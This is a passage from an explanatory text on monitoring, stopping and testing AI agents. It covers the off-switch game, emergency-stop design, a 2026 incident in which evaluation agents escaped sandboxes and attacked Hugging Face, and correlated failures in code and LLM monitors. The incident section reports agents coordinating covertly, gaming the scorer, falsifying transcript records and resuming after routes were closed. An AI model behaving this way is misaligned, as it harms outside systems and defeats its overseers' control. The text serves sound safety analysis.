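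Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operators have designed a correct reward function. Their method keeps interruptions from distorting what the agent learns from that function. If the reward function omits the scientists' plot, a safely interruptible rover will learn to drive across it, although the operators can still stop the rover each time.

### The off-switch game

An agent that can plan ahead can avoid being stopped even if it has never been stopped before. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that an agent will by default resist being switched off if it understands that this would keep it from reaching its goals. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it aims at what the human wants and is uncertain about what that is.

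The off-switch game has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the rover has found an unusual rock. Drilling it is worth +10 to the scientists with probability 0.6, but with probability 0.4 it would spoil something they need, at a value of −10. The rover's options are worth:

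- Drill at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Drop the idea: 0.
- Ask an operator who never makes a mistake: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Asking is worth 4 more than drilling because the operator blocks drilling only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could do either good or harm. They compare this to the value of free information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

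Real operators make mistakes. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Asking beats drilling at once only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot gives the action a probability p of being good, asking is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10. Asking is better only if e is less than 1 − p, so the human must be less likely to be wrong than the action is to be bad by the robot's estimate.

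Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × R − |μ| × C.

Here R measures how strongly the human's decision depends on the action's true value, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty increases the incentive, while a human who decides almost at random reduces it. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger an off switch.

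The weakness of this approach is that the robot makes the calculation with its own figures. The table shows what happens if those figures are wrong.

| The rover's estimate that drilling is good | Its estimate of the operator's error rate | Value of drilling | Value of asking | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Asks |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 2 | 5.5 | Asks |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Drills |
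| 0.99 | 0.05 | 9.8 | 9.4 | Drills |

Suppose the second row gives the true figures. A rover will drill without asking if it wrongly estimates the operator's error rate at 0.5, or if it is 99 per cent sure of the rock. In either case, the scientists get an average value of 2 instead of 5.5.

The forbidden plot is a worse case. If the rover's model omits the plot, the rover has no uncertainty about it and calculates that driving across is certainly good (p = 1). Even a tiny chance of operator error then makes asking look worse than acting, so the rover has no reason to allow the stop that the omission makes necessary.

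Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that an agent overconfident in its evaluations will be difficult to correct, and leave the effects of a wrong model to future work. They also point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn more from that source, and only then decide whether to act.

Later studies still give uncertainty a central role. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its switch enabled only if it is uncertain. Even then, uncertainty may not be enough, as the third row of the table shows. Too much uncertainty also makes the robot inefficient, because it asks about everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as a fine balance between a robot that is too certain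 to accept correction and one that is too inefficient to be useful.

The game is a good reason to build agents that ask before they act, but a poor basis for an emergency stop because the stop has to work when the agent's model is wrong.

### Where to put the stop

A stop in the actuator path is a switch between the agent's software and whatever it can move or change. On the rover, the switch sits between the controllers and the wheel motors. In a software agent, it can be the gateway that handles every tool call, or the credentials that the tools require. The stop doesn't depend on the planner. Alternatively, the operator can send a goal, such as "hold a safe state", that every component accepts and ranks above all its other goals.

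| | Switch in the actuator path | Top-priority goal in every component |
|---|---|---|
| If the planner's model is wrong | Still works | Works if the components still handle goals correctly |
| Reaching a safe state | Only if the designer builds it into the switch | The components can brake, fold the arm and save data in a sensible order |
| Attempts to resume | Likely unless someone also cancels the old goal | None while the stop goal is in force |
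| Main weakness | A path to the outside that doesn't go through the switch | A fault in software or data that the components share |

Cutting the power can be an unsafe way to stop. On the gravel slope described earlier, it let the rover roll back into a boulder, so the switch should also lock the parking brake. The stop goal can fail too. If the rover's state estimator wrongly reports that the wheels are still, every component will treat the goal as already achieved while the rover keeps driving.

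Because these weaknesses differ, it makes sense to use both. The operator sends the goal first, and the switch acts if its own sensor shows that the wheels are still turning a few seconds later. The wait has to be short, because a rover that does not respond to the goal and is moving at 2 m/s travels 8 metres during a 4-second wait and another 2 metres while braking at 1 m/s². If someone is standing 5 metres ahead, the operator needs a button that triggers the switch at once.

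### What companies were doing in 2025 and 2026

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it acts, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or refers the problem to a person. The need for such monitoring depends on how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could reverse its effects, and how much the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that transfers money and chooses its own tools needs more monitoring than one that drafts a website with a fixed set of tools.

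Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its users or miss critical failures.

Checks across several steps matter more as agents work for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of the agent's whole sequence of actions, and gave users more visibility and control. OpenAI says persistence helps such models solve hard problems but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

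OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, it found evidence that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the agents' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

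METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

These tests would have received a mixed assessment under Partnership on AI's three factors. The stakes were high and the agents had wide freedom to act, but the framework counts work in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, as reversible. That assumption was fair only as long as the sandbox kept the agents' actions from affecting anything outside it.

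OpenAI supervised the tests by restricting the agents' network access, running a security monitoring tool and keeping staff on call. It also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes as it works, but these had focused on internal coding, not research workloads. The table summarises OpenAI's account of the main signals.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
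|---|---|---|
| 27 June | The security tool detected suspicious network activity | Staff traced it to the agents' test and advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of an internal service that the agents had been using | Staff found that agents had compromised the service, rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July |
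| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, unaware of its own agents' role |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the first of these signals. The monitor raised an alarm two weeks before the attack, and the responders correctly linked it to the agents. In Johnson and colleagues' chain of steps, detection and at least part of the diagnosis worked, but the choice of response failed.

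An internal team had observed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or what the agents' communication meant.

Closing the routes in July did not change the agents' goal. Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had a new message board and internet access again. Similarly, if a rover's operators block one path to the plot but leave its goal the same, its planner will treat the block as an obstacle and look for another path.

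In many cases, the goal was also impossible to achieve honestly. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The agent in the simulated factory could drop an impossible goal because it had a short, fixed list of actions and could establish that none of them would work. An agent that can write and run its own programs has no such list, so it can nearly always find something else to try. OpenAI found that agents allowed to work for longer were more likely to join the message board.

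OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. In both accounts, the agents were pursuing a passing score instead of using the skill that the test was supposed to measure.

METR also reports that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. This is hard to reconcile with the off-switch game, in which a robot that learns that the human doesn't want an action has no reason to take it, because its only aim is to serve the human. These agents had at least some information that the attack was unwanted and went ahead. If their training had taught them to pursue a score, more uncertainty about human wishes would not have helped much.

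### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* on 26 August 2026, together with a technical report that sets out the company's changes, some of which were already in place and others still in development. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and is extending chain-of-thought monitoring, aiming to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools.

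The new alarm rules address the mistake of 27 June more directly. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity, and the most serious alarms page someone at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The people on call needed a reason to stop the run in June, but now they need a reason to let it continue, which is the same default that protects a Simplex design if its decision logic crashes.

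Even an hour can be too long. On 11 July, agents shared credentials for Hugging Face's systems less than half an hour after first obtaining them. The rule would have acted too late if the first alarm had been about that step, but it could have worked in response to the alarms from the preceding weeks. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

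Stopping the agents was slow. OpenAI began to shut down the tests on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. It reported that all workloads using that family of models had stopped by 23 July, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July. It is now developing tools that can find and halt tests across the company by workload, agent or type of test. An operator with hundreds of agents needs to know which ones are running before either kind of stop can work.

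OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its search for this type of behaviour after learning what had happened, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitors would detect something new. METR's investigation did not cover the planned changes. OpenAI also reports that in early experiments, the review system from its coding product flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. The system uses a second model to examine actions that need special permission before they take effect.

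A monitor of this kind also depends on a truthful record of what the agent did. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that the agents were mostly trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than human reviewers. The two findings may concern different records. The safe design is for the system that executes the tool calls to write the log and store it where the agent cannot change it.

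## Testing whether the monitoring works

The rover now has a power manager that checks its own battery figures, a monitoring layer that can refuse a drive, and a stop that its operators can trigger. Engineers test these with fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults in a simulator or on a test vehicle and recording how the monitors respond.

### Injecting the faults

The fault list supplies the first tests, but the planner and the monitors need faults of their own.

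| Where the fault goes | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A component | Gives the simulated battery 480 watt-hours instead of 600 | The power manager lowers its estimate, and the rover skips the fifth rock |
| The planner | Moves its deadline for dusk to 19:00 | The monitoring layer rejects the plan that ends at 18:40 |
| A first response | Makes the power manager ignore a short circuit | The monitoring layer cuts the current within 90 seconds |
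| A monitor | Makes the monitoring layer approve everything | The power manager's impossible test request exposes the fault |
| Two places at once | Ages the battery cell and makes the layer approve everything | The rover stops safely, with its radio working |

Where a fault enters the system affects which checks the test covers. If a tester overwrites the power manager's output with 300 watt-hours, the fault bypasses the voltage check inside the power manager, so that check goes untested. Changing the simulated battery instead lets the fault spread as a real one would.

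Each run shows whether a monitor detected the fault, how long the response took, and how much of its goal the agent still achieved. The slowest response matters more than the average. If a dead short becomes critical after 90 seconds, a layer that usually responds in 46 seconds but occasionally takes 100 will sometimes be too late to save the power line. To judge recovery, the tester also needs runs without the monitoring and runs without the fault for comparison, much as the LAAS researchers had for their altered planning models. Measuring false alarms requires long fault-free runs, because agents operate without faults most of the time.

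### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of faulty steps and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of sound ones, and one step in 1,000 is faulty. In 100,000 steps, 100 are faulty and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 sound steps. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9 per cent, are correct.

Improving the detection rate would hardly help. Even if the monitor caught every fault, only 9.1 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to about half.

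Injection tests can hide this problem because they usually contain far more faults than real work does. If half the steps in a test are faulty, 99 per cent of the same monitor's alarms will be correct. Testers should therefore report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and use them with the fault rate they expect in service to calculate the share of true alarms.

Whether 9 per cent is acceptable depends on how the rover responds to an alarm. There are about ten false alarms for every true one, so by the inequality of Anderson and colleagues, the benefit of responding to a real fault must be at least ten times the loss from an unnecessary response. Taking a second voltage reading easily meets that condition, but parking the rover for a day may not.

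Built-in detection multiplies the number of monitors that can raise a false alarm. If ten components each have a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one on a sound step is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 per cent.

To keep the whole agent's false-alarm rate at 1 per cent, each monitor would need a rate of about 0.1 per cent. Alternatively, the agent could respond only when at least two of the ten monitors raise an alarm together, which lowers the rate to 0.4 per cent. But it would then ignore any fault that only one monitor can detect, such as the aged battery cell.

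### What 300 caught faults show

Even if the monitors catch all 300 faults that testers inject, the true miss rate could still be above zero. With a miss rate of q, the chance of catching all 300 is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is just under 5 per cent when q is 1 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent.

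As a rule of thumb, if a monitor misses none of the faults in a test, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its miss rate is three divided by the number of faults. Showing a miss rate below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 faults with no misses.

The 300 faults have to be independent and representative of the faults the agent will encounter. Injecting the same short circuit 300 times is little better than injecting it once, and injecting 300 different short circuits does not test whether the monitoring detects clock errors.

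Very high reliability would take far too long to demonstrate by testing. US aviation rules, for example, in practice allow critical systems on airliners no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of thumb, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, even if it is fault-tolerant.

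Multiplying the miss rates of two separately tested monitors gives their combined miss rate only if the monitors fail independently. Butler and Finelli reject this method too, because experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such high levels of reliability.

### When two monitors miss the same fault

If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, they jointly miss 1 per cent. If their misses are correlated, the joint miss rate is

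p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the miss rate of each monitor and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent monitors to 1 for monitors that always miss the same faults. At a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent. When the first monitor misses a fault, the second now misses it 55 per cent of the time, instead of 10.

This quantifies common-cause failure. A tester can measure it by running both monitors on the same faults and counting the faults that both miss. Of 300 injected faults, independent monitors would both miss about three, whereas monitors with a correlation of 0.5 would both miss 16 or 17.

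### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The classic evidence that separately built software fails together comes from N-version programming. In this method, several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested the method in 1984 and reported on the test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

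Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of tests. Passing 200 acceptance tests could not rule out a failure rate that low. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

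Contact between students is an unlikely explanation, since the common faults examined involved programs from both universities. Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. Other coincident failures came from different mistakes in apparently unrelated parts of the programs, when the same input led each program into a calculation that it got wrong. Two monitors with different code and different bugs can therefore miss the same fault.

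### The dispute

Algirdas Avižienis, an early proponent of N-version programming, rejected the experiment, as did several of his former students. They said the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Avižienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In his group's study at the University of California, Los Angeles, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

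Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed out that the Los Angeles study counted identical faults but did not report whether failures coincided. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs again found that failures were not independent. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, were among the co-authors of its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

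The evidence on independence favours Knight and Leveson. Avižienis's conjecture about a stricter process could still be right, but testing it would require teams to write the same program under both processes.

Knight and Leveson's figures show that redundancy helps. A single program failed in 0.07 per cent of tests on average, and a group of three failed in 0.004 per cent, about 17 times less often. Independent failures would have brought the rate down to roughly 0.0001 per cent, so a designer who assumed independence would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of almost 40.

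### The same test with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. It used the original specification with 23 language models and three programming languages.

| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the acceptance tests | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
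| Tests on which two or more would fail if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Tests on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

Many of the agents' programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger than necessary. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by several agents.

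Ron and colleagues still recommend the method, because groups of three failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. But much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake, because a group fails whenever two of its three members make it.

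Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used twelve models and 224 programming problems to test which kinds of variety make programs fail more independently. Groups of five programs achieved 44 per cent of the gain that fully independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, the figure fell to 24 per cent. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also coincided more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a problem for monitoring, because an agent most needs an independent check in unusual situations.

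### Language models that judge other models

Many agents now use a language model as a monitor, which may miss the agent's errors if it would make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges tended to overrate weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

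Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation ρ for models choosing the better of two answers. The average was 0.21 for ten judges based on small open models and 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. If these figures held for two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of faults, the joint miss rate would be 2.9 per cent at the lower correlation and 6.0 per cent at the higher one.

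To show how little extra information such judges add, Hossain and colleagues convert n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

By this measure, the ten small judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three frontier judges to only 1.4. The frontier judges were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, far more often than the small ones, so a frontier judge is still the better choice if the agent can have only one. But adding a second frontier judge helps less than its accuracy suggests.

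The correlation between frontier and small judges was only 0.07, but mixing them did not always help. On one set of questions, a mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, while the three frontier judges alone were right 93.3 per cent. On a set about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0.

Shared errors also weaken an arrangement in which a cheap monitor decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a more expensive monitor. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. When one of them was confidently wrong, language models made the same error 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if their errors were independent. For the other, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9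 per cent. Even with ideal settings, passing on the uncertain cases improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the human labels, since two judges that are both right will appear to share an error if the label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by reversing up to 10 per cent of the labels at random, which barely changed the correlation. Systematic labelling errors could still distort it. All these judges also assessed finished answers rather than the steps of a working agent. A designer should therefore measure the correlation between the agent's own monitors instead of assuming it is 0.21 or 0.56.

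The results still support Kennedy's advice that monitors should examine different things. Using another company's model as the monitor avoids only some of the planner's errors, possibly because the two models learned from overlapping data. A mistake in a specification that both follow will also mislead both.

### Finding the step that went wrong

When a test run fails, engineers have to work out which component made the decisive mistake and which monitor should have caught it. For a team of language-model agents, the evidence may be a long message log in which several agents made mistakes.

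*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a classification of multi-agent failures into 14 types. These form three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. MAST can help testers see which types of fault their injection tests have left out, but it does not locate the mistake in a particular log.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can identify the decisive error in a failed task. The paper defines this as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. When the rover runs out of charge on the way home, the decisive error is the power manager's earlier estimate of 300 watt-hours, even though the planner's decision to visit the fifth rock looks like the mistake.

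The Who&When dataset contains 184 labelled failures from 127 agent systems. Models were tested on finding the agent responsible for each failure and the exact step where it went wrong. They read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly halved the part left to search. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

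People also found the task hard. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of them. Fault injection avoids much of this work because the tester already knows where and when the fault began. A designer can use runs with injected faults to measure how well an automatic log reader works before relying on it for real failures.

### Which arrangement is easier to test

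A separate monitoring layer is usually smaller than the agent it watches, and testers can examine it on its own. They can send it thousands of drive requests and compare each decision with the correct one, or prove that a simple braking rule is correct. But the layer has to handle combinations of facts from the whole rover, so it has many possible inputs even when the program is small.

Engineers can test each built-in check separately, as soon as its component is ready. A battery and a drill on a test bench are enough to show that the power manager detects a short circuit. Testing the components together is harder, because ten checks form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the result may also depend on which check responds first. On the gravel slope, the navigator and the power manager would together have wrecked the rover, even though each would have passed its individual tests.

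Testers can test fewer combinations by concentrating on responses that affect the same hardware. JPL's rule for subsystems also helps, because a local response that cannot affect another subsystem needs fewer joint tests.

Neither arrangement is therefore clearly easier to test. A fair comparison would inject the same faults into the same agent under each arrangement of its monitors. The NASA survey could not do this because its eight projects had different missions.

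### Faults that nobody thought to inject

The 1 per cent limit derived from 300 caught faults applies only to the kinds of fault that the testers injected. If the testers worked from the same list of faults as the monitors' designers, the tests will omit any fault the designers overlooked. For example, a team that left the scientists' plot out of the rules will probably leave it out of the tests too.

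The reference answers used for comparison can have the same weakness. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that a fault shared by all 27 programs and the reference program would have gone unnoticed.

A partial remedy is to have people who have not seen the monitors write some of the faults, and to keep those faults from the designers until the design is final. If the monitors catch 99 per cent of the listed faults but only 48 of the outsiders' 60 (80 per cent), the gap gives a rough idea of how much the design depends on its list, although the outsiders will have overlooked some faults too.

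Testers can also inject an effect without choosing a cause. They might drain the rover's battery at an unexplained rate, or make it arrive late at every rock. If the monitoring layer still brings the rover home, it should cope with any cause that has the same effect, including ones nobody has imagined. This works well for a rule about charge or time, but it does not cover a new kind of harm, because the tester has to know which effect to inject.

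Real failures can reveal such harm, but only after the fault has happened at least once outside a test. Engineers can then turn these failures into new tests, as OpenAI did after it paused its model for long tasks.
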